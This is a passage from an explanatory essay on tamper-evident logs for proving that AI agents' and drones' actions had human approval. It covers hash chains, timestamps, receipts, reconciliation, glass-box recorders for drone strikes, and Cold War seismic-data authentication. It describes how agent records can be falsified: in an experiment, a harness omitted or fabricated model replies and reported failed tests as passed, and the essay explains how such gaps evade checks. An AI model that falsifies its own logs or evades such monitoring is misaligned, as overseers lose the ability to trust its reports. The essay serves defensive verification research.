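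Each record needs its own random value. If all the records in a log shared one, revealing it for a single inspection would expose every other record to guessing. A Merkle tree makes this more important, because the proof for one entry usually includes the hash of the entry next to it. Without separate random values, an inspector allowed to see only the approval of one strike could guess the details of another. The owner must also keep the random values safe, because no one can check a record whose value is lost.

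### A recorder for AI agents

Brömme combines several of these tools in a black box for AI agents, a protected recorder whose full contents stay with the party being inspected. The design captures an event, puts it in a fixed form, hashes it and stores the hash in an outside system. It then issues a certificate that an auditor can later use to check the original. The events include messages between agents, requests to people, those people's decisions, and the agents' use of tools. A sample entry names the sender, the recipient and the applicable policy, and contains hashes of the message and its context. It has no field for a secret random value, so a firm with short or predictable records would have to add one.

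A log must be kept where the system it records cannot alter it. Brömme therefore assumes that the hashes are stored on a blockchain, a shared database maintained by many separate computers, although a public log or a timestamping service could also serve this purpose.

Recording every message individually would be expensive, so Brömme suggests collecting routine events into a Merkle tree and periodically storing only its root. Approvals, data transfers and changes to access rights might be recorded immediately. However, someone who can label an action as routine gains time to change its record before the next root is stored.

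The order of hashes on a blockchain can also mislead an inspector. If several agents submit hashes at once, fees and network delays may decide which the blockchain records first. Brömme proposes a separate controller that numbers the events and links each to the one before. An inspector then depends on this controller to tell whether an approval came before a payment. Splitting the controller's signing key among several parties would make the key harder to misuse, but Brömme warns that the shares might all be in the same compromised environment.

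The design includes a monitor that regularly compares the stored originals with their hashes and records the results. This could reveal a missing file while there is still time to find a backup. Brömme presents the system as an architecture and has not measured its speed or security.

### Keeping the evidence valid for decades

Under Haber and Stornetta's scheme, a timestamp is void if nobody can produce the document it refers to. A state could therefore delete the video of a strike and leave its hash in the log. The inspector would know that something was missing but not what it showed. If a treaty makes losing a required record a breach, that rule should cover the originals and the random values as well as the log. The proofs are easier to preserve, because someone who keeps a document and its 20 hashes needs only the published root to prove the document was logged, even if the log disappears.

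A signature also becomes weaker evidence if its key is later stolen. A thief who steals an operator's key in 2028 can sign an approval and date it 2026, and it would look no different from one the operator signed in 2026. Bayer and colleagues solve this by timestamping the document together with its signature while the key is still safe. The timestamp then shows that the signature existed before the theft.

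A broken hash function does more damage. Haber and Stornetta observed that when a method breaks, every timestamp that relied on it comes into question, whereas payments made before the break remain valid. The owner has to renew the timestamps with a better method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed stamping only the old certificate again, which Bayer and colleagues later corrected. A certificate contains only the old hash of the document, so if someone has found two documents with that hash, the renewed certificate fits both. The new timestamp must therefore cover the document and the certificate together. An outside body that holds only hashes needs the cooperation of whoever has the originals to do this.

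Two warnings in late 2026 made this maintenance more urgent. The first concerned lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a US signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking even the weakest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

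The second warning matters more for approvals people sign today. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery, unrelated to Anthropic's published attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Officials have not said which algorithms it affects.

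Outside experts have tried to work it out from guidance the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the same day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. These include P-256 and Ed25519, both commonly used for digital signatures. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger alternatives. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. NIST is now reviewing its older standards and plans to retire them sooner. According to CyberScoop, it had planned to deprecate methods such as RSA by 2030.

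An organisation can protect the signed approvals it has on file without knowing who is right. It can hash each approval together with its signature and have outsiders record the hash now, before anyone can forge signatures of that kind. This works because neither the links of a hash chain nor a root printed in a newspaper depends on signatures. In September, Brömme noted that NIST still approved SHA-256 but chose the longer SHA-512 for records that must last. Witnesses do rely on signatures, so they will need to switch to new keys and re-sign the existing roots while their old signatures are still trustworthy.

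## Finding actions that left no record

Witnesses, timestamps and fresh signatures can preserve a strike log for decades, but they protect only the entries someone made. If a drone launches a missile and nobody logs the launch, the log still passes every check. This makes the seventh claim about the strike, that no other launch lacked approval, the hardest to prove.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

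Zhao and colleagues' proof that a firm cannot support a claim from its own records alone also covers missing entries. Suppose an agent sends two emails under valid grants, then sends a third without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log, its signatures and any checkpoint that an outsider holds are then the same as if the agent had sent only the first two. An auditor with no other evidence must conclude that the claim that every email had a grant is undecidable.

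To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any email sent without a grant, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

### A second record outside the agent

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on the harness, which is the program that connects an AI model to its tools and records what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because nobody changed them after aider wrote them.

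A ledger outside the harness exposed all 28. It logged every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A checking program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or changed.

In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions found real gaps in 15 of those 84. The gaps came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent several requests at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A log can therefore be incomplete without any deceit.

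Without a second record to compare against, it is hard to tell whether a record is missing something, even by reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether aider's records were faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

Whoever runs the computer could rewrite the ledger. The company that provided the AI model had separate copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and these matched the ledger exactly. But such copies show only what the harness sent to the model. When the researchers made a harness report failed software tests as passed, the false results also appeared in the message log. The log of programs had recorded the actual failures in all 11 runs where this happened. For approvals too, a log of messages is weaker evidence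 than a log of what the machine did.

### A lock that requires an approval

If a machine cannot act without a valid approval, the inspector can rule out unapproved actions without a complete log. Agent Step-Up's gateway works this way for payments. Zhao and colleagues suggest the same for the email firm, where the mail gateway would check for a grant before delivering each message. This check would have stopped the email to the press.

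A lock fails if there is a way around it, such as a second bank login. Dai and colleagues closed such routes in their 84 runs by giving each run a network whose only exit was through the program that kept the ledger. No other outside connection succeeded. A firm could do this for agents on its own servers, but it would first have to find all of those agents.

A drone could have a lock between its computer and its missile release that opens only for a signed approval. But the inspected party owns the drone and can rewire it around the lock. An armed force may also want an override in case the approval system fails. The override would need its own tamper-evident record, or it would become the easiest way to launch without approval.

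### Receipts from whoever receives the action

A firm can delete a payment from its own log but not from the payee's. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents with a four-step protocol called Sello.

1. The agent gives an online service a signed token that authorises its request. The token contains the public key of the agent's owner, and the agent cannot replace that key without invalidating the signature.
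2. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the time, the kind of action, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and posts it to a public log.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts with the token's hash, then checks and decrypts them.

Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond in Figuera's tests on a laptop, so speed is not a problem. The main obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A law could require receipts, or payment systems could block payments to services that don't issue them.

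Even with wide adoption, an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. A service could also collude with the company running the agent. The public log could return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and those ten would pass every check. The owner can guard against this by searching a full copy of the log or having services post to several logs.

Sello is designed for an owner who distrusts the company running the agent. If the owner is the firm under inspection, the inspector needs the firm's help to read the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key as well, but has not built this. A receipt also does not show that a person approved the request, so the inspector still has to match each receipt to an approval.

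For a missile strike, the closest equivalents to a signed receipt are satellite images, wreckage and reports from the place it hit. These may show that an attack happened without showing who launched the missile.

### Matching approvals against an independent count

Suppose a firm has 1,000 approvals for March, each for one payment, and its bank lists 1,003 payments. Then at least three payments lacked approval. Equal totals would not prove that every payment was approved, because three unapproved payments could offset three approved ones that never went through. The inspector should therefore match each payment to an approval by payee, amount and date.

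Zhao and colleagues recommend checking each payment on the bank's list for a matching approval, and each approval for a matching payment. The first check finds payments without approvals, and the second finds approved payments that are missing from the bank's list, either because nobody made them or because the list is incomplete.

The inspector could compare missile launch approvals with stocks. If a base had 120 missiles on 1 March, received 30 and had 95 on 31 March, it used or lost 55. If the armed force can show 52 approved launches and one test firing, two missiles remain unexplained. They may have been scrapped or miscounted, so the gap does not prove a violation, but the inspector would know which base and month to investigate. The totals can also match despite an unapproved launch, for example if a crew fires a missile at a truck and records it as the test firing.

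### Equipment that nobody declared

A drone the inspector doesn't know about may have no lock, and missiles in a hidden store are missing from every count. In a firm, the equivalent is an agent that an employee runs from a personal email account. Its messages would never pass through the firm's mail gateway. Zhao and colleagues accept that even when two independent records match, an action may have bypassed both.

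If an action left no record, inspectors have to look for physical traces. In November 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that its inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at an undeclared site in Iran. The matter was still unresolved the following March, according to *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020). Such a find can reveal hidden activity, but finding nothing doesn't prove there was none. Physical traces are less useful for inspecting drones, because changing a software setting to let one fire by itself leaves no particles behind.

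### What a random check can find

An inspector with thousands of records may check only a sample. Suppose a log contains 10,000 actions, 50 of which lack approval. An action picked at random has a 99.5% chance of being approved, so the chance that 200 picks are all approved is about 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. The inspector therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation. With 600 picks, the chance is about 95%. The exact figures in the table are slightly higher because the inspector never picks the same action twice.

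| Actions without approval | Check 200 | Check 600 | Check all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, all in the log | 63.7% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 5, all in the log | 9.6% | 26.6% | 100% |
| 1, in the log | 2% | 6% | 100% |
| 50, none in the log | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling works well for catching a firm that often skips approvals, but poorly for catching an armed force that hides one strike. The inspected party should have to hand over the log's latest hash before it learns which actions the inspector has picked, because otherwise it could add the missing approvals to just those records. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, even a sample without violations cannot support a claim about every action.

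A sample from the log can't include actions missing from it, but an auditor can sample a record kept by someone else and check each entry against the log. If the bank lists 10,050 payments, including 50 unapproved ones that the firm left out of its log, a random sample of 200 from the bank's list has about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 50. Financial auditors test for completeness the same way, by checking whether items from outside sources appear in the company's books.

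### When monitoring stations fall silent

Sometimes an inspector knows that a record should exist but doesn't receive it. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed five employees of the state nuclear agency. Analysts concluded that Russia had probably been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia had seven stations that check the air for radioactive particles and report to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). By 13 August, only two were sending data (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

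The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried particles from the blast. The table compares the simulated arrival times, as given in the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, with the dates when four of the stations stopped sending data.

| Station | Stopped sending data | Simulated arrival of particles |
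|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15 to 18 August |

Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues" for the outages. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, called the pattern "fairly suspicious" (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*). His colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extremely unlikely to fail independently within days of each other (Pollack, 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*).

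That calculation makes five separate breakdowns implausible, but a single network fault could have stopped several stations from sending data at once. The fifth station, Peleduy, may have stopped for an innocent reason, since the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists it among the stations that had equipment replaced that year. The timing of the outages at Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo is harder to explain innocently than the number of stations affected.

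By 20 August, the radiation stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again, including the data they had not sent during the outage, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). Late data is more convincing if the station signed it when it took the measurements, because otherwise someone may have edited it before it was sent.

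Even a deliberate shutdown would not have broken a binding rule. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that supplying the data was "entirely voluntary". *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reported that a CTBTO spokesperson confirmed there was no binding obligation, in part because the test-ban treaty was not yet in force. The treaty was still not in force in September 2026, despite 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

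Other gaps in data have had ordinary causes. In 2020, the US State Department accused China of blocking data from its monitoring stations. According to Kimball, a CTBTO spokeswoman explained that transmission had stopped in 2018, after the stations completed certification, and resumed in August 2019, once contracts to run them were in place.

In the Russian case, other records provided evidence of the event despite the missing data from the silent stations. The University of Vienna notes that one seismic station and three stations that detect low-frequency sound had registered it. According to Pollack, Russia's own weather service later reported radioactive substances that confirmed nuclear fission. The missing data might have added details about the missile's engine.

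A gap in the record is less suspicious if gaps often occur innocently. Suppose drone recorders fail on 2% of ordinary flights, and on one flight in 1,000 the crew switches the recorder off to hide an unapproved launch. In 10,000 flights, about 200 gaps would come from faults and 10 from hidden launches. An inspector who treated every gap as proof of a hidden launch would be wrong about 20 times out of 21. The case for an inspection is much stronger if the gap coincides with a reported explosion or a missing missile.

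A treaty can reduce the ambiguity by requiring parties to supply data, limiting how long a gap may last and allowing an inspection when a party exceeds the limit. The test-ban treaty would let its parties request short-notice inspections if it entered into force. Regular signals would also make gaps easier to notice. Figuera suggests that selected services issue receipts at fixed intervals even when the agent does nothing, though the company running the agent could block the receipts. A drone could send the latest hash of its log every minute. But in wartime its crew could blame any missing signals on jamming, and an inspector who arrives months later may be unable to tell whether that was true.

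## Recording a remote weapon attack for later inspection

Altmann points out that armed forces are unlikely to let inspectors watch a battle live, because that could hinder the fighting and give the enemy useful information. Inspectors will therefore have to check a drone strike afterward, perhaps months later. Gubrud and Altmann sketched a scheme for this in 2013, and Altmann restated it with some changes in 2024. The armed force records each attack and keeps the recordings. A treaty body collects only hashes and times, and can later ask for a recording and check that nobody has altered it.

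### From the console to the treaty body

For the strike on the truck, the scheme would have seven steps.

1. Record the operator. The console saves the video and other data on the operator's screen, along with the commands it receives. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console. The record also includes codes for the operator and for the commander who answers for the attack. Each code might be in a physical key that its holder must look after at all times and without which the weapon doesn't work.
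2. Select the part that matters. The main record runs from just before the operator selects the truck until shortly after the command to fire.
3. Seal it. A glass box at the console stores the hash of this record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a use-of-force identifier.
4. Record the weapon. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the launch by itself, from a signal that the drone gives it, or both. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
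5. Link the two records. Right after the attack, the console sends its identifier to the drone, where the glass box stores a copy. The copy is evidence that this drone was in contact with this console.
6. Collect the identifiers. Inspectors visit from time to time, download the contents of the glass boxes and check that the boxes work and that nobody has installed them wrongly. For more frequent collection, Altmann suggests that the armed force copy the identifiers to a national server, from which the treaty body could download them.
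7. Ask for the original. The treaty body picks an attack, either at random or because something about it looked suspicious. The state hands over the recordings, and the treaty body checks them against the hashes it already holds.

Altmann expects the last step to come months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year.

If both glass boxes record accurately, an inspector learns more than from a signed approval. The truck on the operator's screen should also appear in the drone's data, so the inspector may be able to detect a mismatch between the approved action and the one carried out. Brömme lists this kind of mismatch as a threat for AI agents too. The film of the hands gives some evidence that a person pressed the button.

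Many drones explode on their target and would destroy their own glass box. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This is practical but weaker, because both hashes come from the station and a forger no longer has to tamper with two glass boxes to make them agree. The drone's data also stops before the explosion, so it can't show what the drone hit. Altmann says the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

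### A strike timed in seconds

The scheme relies on the command having an earlier time stamp than the launch, but neither version gives a figure for how accurate the clocks must be. Clock accuracy matters when the two events are only seconds apart, as in this invented timeline.

| True time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:40 | Operator selects the truck | Console video |
| 14:02:57 | Operator gives the command to fire | Time in the console's glass box |
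| 14:02:58 | Command reaches the drone | Drone's data |
| 14:03:00 | Missile leaves the drone | Time in the drone's glass box |
| 14:03:05 | Main console record ends | Hash in the console's glass box |
| 14:03:07 | Identifier reaches the drone | Copy in the drone's glass box |

Suppose each clock may be wrong by up to half a second in either direction. If one runs fast and the other slow, the recorded gap between command and launch can be wrong by up to a full second. Suppose also that a command takes at least a second to reach the drone. The command can then have caused the launch only if the true gap was at least a second.

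| Recorded gap | Possible true gap | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds | 2.0 to 4.0 seconds | The command came early enough |
| 1.2 seconds | 0.2 to 2.2 seconds | Undecidable |
| Launch 0.6 seconds before command | Launch 1.6 seconds before to 0.4 seconds after command | The command came too late, which counts against the state |

On these assumptions, the command came early enough if it was stamped at least two seconds before the launch, and too late if the launch has the earlier stamp. If the command was stamped less than two seconds before the launch, the record can't settle the question. The 1.2-second gap would pass under Gubrud and Altmann's rule because the command has the earlier stamp, but an inspector shouldn't treat that as proof that the command came early enough.

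Some other orderings count against the state even if the two clocks disagree. If the console's record shows the command to fire before the selection of the truck, a difference between the clocks can't explain it, because both times come from the same clock. A launch with no command recorded at any console is even stronger evidence against the state. A command with no launch usually has an innocent explanation, such as a failed missile or a cancelled attack.

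Half a second is also optimistic unless the clocks are regularly corrected. A quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month between inspections. Glass boxes could take the time from navigation satellites, but an enemy can jam those signals, and the drone's owner could send the box false ones.

A small change would avoid most of this problem. The console could send a hash of its record so far with the command, and the drone's glass box could use one clock to time both the command's arrival and the launch. The existing identifier can't do this because it reaches the drone only after the attack.

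### Cheating with working glass boxes

Even a perfect clock can show only that the command came first, and the drone might have fired without it. A useful test would be whether the drone held fire when operators refused an attack. If it proposed 1,000 targets, operators refused 100, and it held fire all 100 times, it probably would not have fired without the command. But the scheme creates an identifier only when someone uses a weapon, so the treaty body would never learn of the refusals. Sealing records of the refusals too would take little extra work.

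Inspecting the part of the drone that releases the missile is another way to show that the command mattered. CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes opening only that part to inspectors, who would trace where its instructions can come from. If any can come from a part they cannot inspect, they must assume that AI could order an attack. A short, readable program at the boundary between the open and closed parts could block orders to fire unless they came from a human source, and inspectors could keep a hash of its code to detect later changes. CSET concedes that many existing systems would need substantial redesign.

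The "human source" could itself be a machine. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report on how states could check AI agreements, note that a remote automated system could send the firing signal to a drone that cannot fire on its own. Gubrud and Altmann's film of the operator's hands would make this harder to hide. But the film would not help against a state that told a soldier to press the button whenever a light came on, because every recording would be genuine.

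A state could also fabricate the footage before hashing it. Harack and colleagues ask whether the data stored in military facilities is the data the machine worked with.

If the glass box computes the hash a few seconds after the command, a forger must have a convincing film of an operator attacking this truck ready by then. The forger could film the operator's hands in advance and have software add the drone's live video to the screen in the film. This is difficult but not obviously beyond an armed force that has planned for it. Forgery becomes much easier if the glass box accepts a time supplied by the console, because the forger then has until the next inspection.

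States could cheat more simply by keeping weapons outside the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but an unregistered drone would have no glass box for inspectors to read. Inspection would be a large job even if states complied. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. If an inspector could check 100 glass boxes a day, checking a million would take 40 inspectors a year of 250 working days. Keeping the boxes at the control stations, as Altmann proposes for drones that explode, would reduce this work considerably.

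Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large drone that flies for years, but less convincing for small drones that an army buys by the thousand and expects to lose on their first flight.

### When jamming breaks the link

Radio jamming can greatly reduce the range and usefulness of remotely controlled weapons, as Harack and colleagues note, although some drones avoid it by using a fibre-optic cable. Jamming would also leave gaps in the scheme's evidence, and how suspicious a gap is depends on when the link failed.

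If the link fails after the command arrives, the console records the command and the drone records the launch, but the drone never receives the identifier. Inspectors should expect some cases like this in any war. If the link fails before the command arrives, a drone under human control has to hold fire. Jamming therefore cannot excuse a launch for which no console recorded a command. To explain such a launch, the state would have to claim that the console's glass box had broken or been destroyed by the enemy, and inspectors could ask to see the remains.

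Attacks by drones that explode are harder to judge afterward because the drones must transmit their data before the attack, and an enemy has a strong reason to jam them near the target. If the jamming works, the only record is missing the last seconds, when the drone may have switched to choosing its own target.

### What the identifiers and recordings reveal

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a leak of the treaty body's database would reveal only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each identifier also contains a time. An enemy with the list could count the attacks in each hour and see when operations slowed. If it knew which console each identifier came from, it could also count the active consoles. Lists that inspectors collect every few months would be out of date by the time they leaked. Altmann's national server would make collection more frequent and a leak more harmful.

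Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to hide the tempo of operations. The armed force could send its hashes in daily or weekly bundles, or combine them in a Merkle tree so that the treaty body receives a single root and cannot tell how many devices it covers. Either method gives a forger more time to improve a fake film before its hash is sent.

The other way is to transmit at fixed intervals, whether or not anything happens. For example, 20 consoles could each send one hash a minute, or 28,800 a day, which is less than a megabyte at 32 bytes per hash. If every record included a secret random value, the hashes from a quiet day would look the same as those from a day of heavy fighting. A forger would have about a minute to forge a record before its hash was sent.

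The original recordings are far more sensitive than the identifiers. Harack and colleagues warn that anyone who examined the recordings would inevitably learn about a state's operations, personnel and equipment. They would prefer to have a computer check the recordings without showing them to anyone, but consider this extremely difficult, partly because legal rules are hard to turn into a program.

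Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details to an inquiry. To allow this, the glass box would have to hash the recording in short pieces and store the root of a Merkle tree built from those hashes, instead of a single hash of the whole recording. The state could then show only the ten seconds around the command. But it might choose the ten seconds that suited it best, so the treaty would need to specify which pieces an inspector can demand.

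A delay makes disclosure easier for states to accept. Altmann would have the state hand over the data after about a year, once it no longer matters to the conflict. But a war can last much longer than that, and old footage may still show how well a drone's cameras work. Harack and colleagues think that checking the records even years later might deter some misuse, but they expect other states to trust such a slow system less.

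### Would it deter a state from cheating?

In a 2014 post, Gubrud and Altmann argued that rigorous checks of suspected attacks should be a sufficient deterrent when combined with other measures, including visits to the places where states develop and store such weapons and intelligence work to find any large programme. Together, they thought, these measures should make the risk of getting caught outweigh an uncertain military benefit. They also raised the possibility of a quota of random inspections.

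Inspectors who checked only a small quota of randomly chosen attacks would probably miss a single faked approval. Even if they picked the attack with the faked approval, they would still have to recognise the fake, and nobody knows how often they would.

CSET starts from the more pessimistic assumption that a state with enough will and resources can deceive any inspection. It cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, under which verification is effective if it detects an important violation early enough for the other side to respond. A recording that arrives a year later would often fail this test, but it could still meet CSET's more modest aim of leaving a state that is considering cheating unsure whether it would be caught.

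Altmann claims only "an adequate degree of certainty" for the scheme and says that cheating and countermeasures against it "need to be studied systematically". The claim of deterrence is a reasonable guess until someone does that study.

### Evidence from speed and numbers

Some evidence does not depend on the inspected party's recorders, such as a reaction so fast that it may show no person was involved. If the picture takes a second to reach the console and the command takes a second to return, a drone that fires 1.5 seconds after a truck leaves a tunnel cannot be obeying someone who saw the truck come out. But an operator might have expected the truck and given the order beforehand, so the inspector would want to see that order in the record.

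The number of attacks can be just as revealing. Suppose observers count 300 separate strikes in ten minutes, and the armed force has 20 consoles with one operator each. Each operator would have handled 15 strikes, with 40 seconds per strike to look at the target, check what it was, give the command and move on. That pace is suspicious but possible, especially if other people had found the targets earlier. The busiest minute may be more informative than the average. If 100 of the strikes came within one minute, each operator had 12 seconds per strike.

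Altmann suggests a similar test for swarms: looking for more independently moving groups than the available operators could control. Kallenborn warns that drones on preprogrammed routes can also attack in large numbers without an operator for each. Inspectors can partly distinguish these from autonomous drones by their behavior, because a drone on a fixed route won't turn to chase a car that has moved.

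The calculation also depends on the number of consoles. If the state had 40 more that it never declared, each strike would have had two minutes instead of 40 seconds, but to use this as a defence the state would have to admit that it had hidden them. If the state sends its hashes in daily bundles to hide the tempo of its strikes from its enemies, the treaty body cannot see the times it needs for this test either, unless it can later require the state to open the bundles.

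### Evidence from wreckage

Crashed drones are another source of evidence. Kallenborn describes drone forensics, in which investigators recover flight logs, images and video from a wreck, trace its parts and work out what its software does. If a drone seems unable to receive outside commands, that is strong evidence that it operated by itself. A chip designed for AI is weaker evidence, because the drone may use it only to steer towards a target that a person chose.

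Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot act alone. CSET is more cautious, which is right for small drones because an ordinary processor may be enough to run their AI. Encryption or a self-destruct device can also thwart investigators.

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Ukraine's military examined this wreck and others, and believes it can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software.

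Accounts of the attack differ on how much the AI controlled. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report that made the case widely known, describes a drone guided entirely by AI. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says that it had no connection to its original operator. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had first directed it towards a specific place. A person therefore seems to have made part of the decision. Inspecting the wreck cannot show whether that part was enough, because the answer depends on how a treaty defines target selection.

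The findings also come from Ukraine, which is a party to the war and held the wreck. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, an independent body could check them by looking for the drone in its register and asking Russia for the identifier that matched the time and place of the attack. A drone missing from the register, or an attack without an identifier, would strengthen Ukraine's case. If Russia produced a recording of an operator choosing the petrol station on a live video feed, the inspectors could check it against the hash and ask Russia how the drone had sent video without a link.

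### Still a proposal

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built or tested the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 version a "conceptual sketch". In 2024, Altmann still listed the glass boxes, the algorithms and the communication with the treaty body as things to develop and test in simulations. Altmann also wanted a study of how to include the automatic missile defences that the treaty would exempt. In 2025, Harack and colleagues still discussed the scheme as a proposal.

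The obstacles are more political than technical. Harack and colleagues think the scheme needs no speculative technology and probably only minor changes to how armed forces handle their data. But they rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify today and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious effort, largely because states guard their weapons so closely. Altmann likewise calls political will the main problem. The November 2026 conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations, although campaigners there counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

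States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. For hardware tests, Altmann points to the UK-Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised checking the dismantling of nuclear warheads. A single armed force could run a similar test on a training range. One team would carry out attacks under human control, another would fake the approvals, and a third would try to tell from the recordings which approvals were real.

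## Building records that rival states can both trust

A trial on an army's own range could show how hard approvals are to fake, but a rival government would still have to trust the equipment. If the inspected state builds the glass boxes, the inspector will suspect that they can sign false records. If the inspector's side builds them, the inspected state will suspect that they secretly report where its consoles are. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument during the Cold War. The Americans saw promises to disarm without adequate checks as empty gestures, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, while the Soviets saw checks on military activity without disarmament as espionage.

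### Why the inspector must not be able to forge either

In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on seismic stations that would check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons led much of the work on authenticating their data. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons explains that the Soviets had to be able to read every message, because otherwise the station could have sent the Americans other information too. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviets couldn't forge a message.

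In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from all of them with a secret key. The Soviets would get the key after the transmission and use it to check that the code concealed nothing. The station could use a new key for each block of data, so the Soviets would wait only about as long as a signal takes to make a round trip by satellite.

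The weakness was that the Americans also had the key, and anyone with the key can make a valid code. If a station reported an explosion, the Soviets could claim that the Americans had invented the data. The United States could still use the data to decide whether to resume its own tests, as it did in 1962 after the Soviets broke a moratorium, but the Soviet claim could seriously weaken its case at the United Nations.

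Digital signatures solved part of the problem. The station could sign each reading with a private key and erase the key if anyone tampered with the equipment. The Soviets would have only the public key, so they could check each message before it left the country but could not forge one. But the Americans would have installed the private key and would know it, so the Soviets could dismiss an incriminating record as American disinformation. A state accused of an unapproved strike could likewise dismiss the records of any glass box whose key the treaty body knew.

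### A chain of signing boxes

Simmons proposed that the Soviet Union, the United States and an arbiter, such as an international body, each supply their own signing equipment. In simplified form, a reading would pass through the station like this.

1. The seismometer produces a reading, and the station adds its name, the time and a message number.
2. The Soviet box signs the reading with a key that only the Soviets know.
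3. The American box signs the Soviet box's output with a key that only the Americans know.
4. The arbiter's box signs the American box's output with a third key.
5. Anyone with the three public keys can check the signatures and read the data.

A forger would need all three private keys. If the Soviets published their own key to disown a record, the other two signatures would still authenticate it. If the Soviets and the arbiter conspired, they could not deceive the Americans without the American key. But they could publish their own two keys and claim that the Americans had forged the record. The Americans would know it was genuine but could no longer prove it to anyone else.

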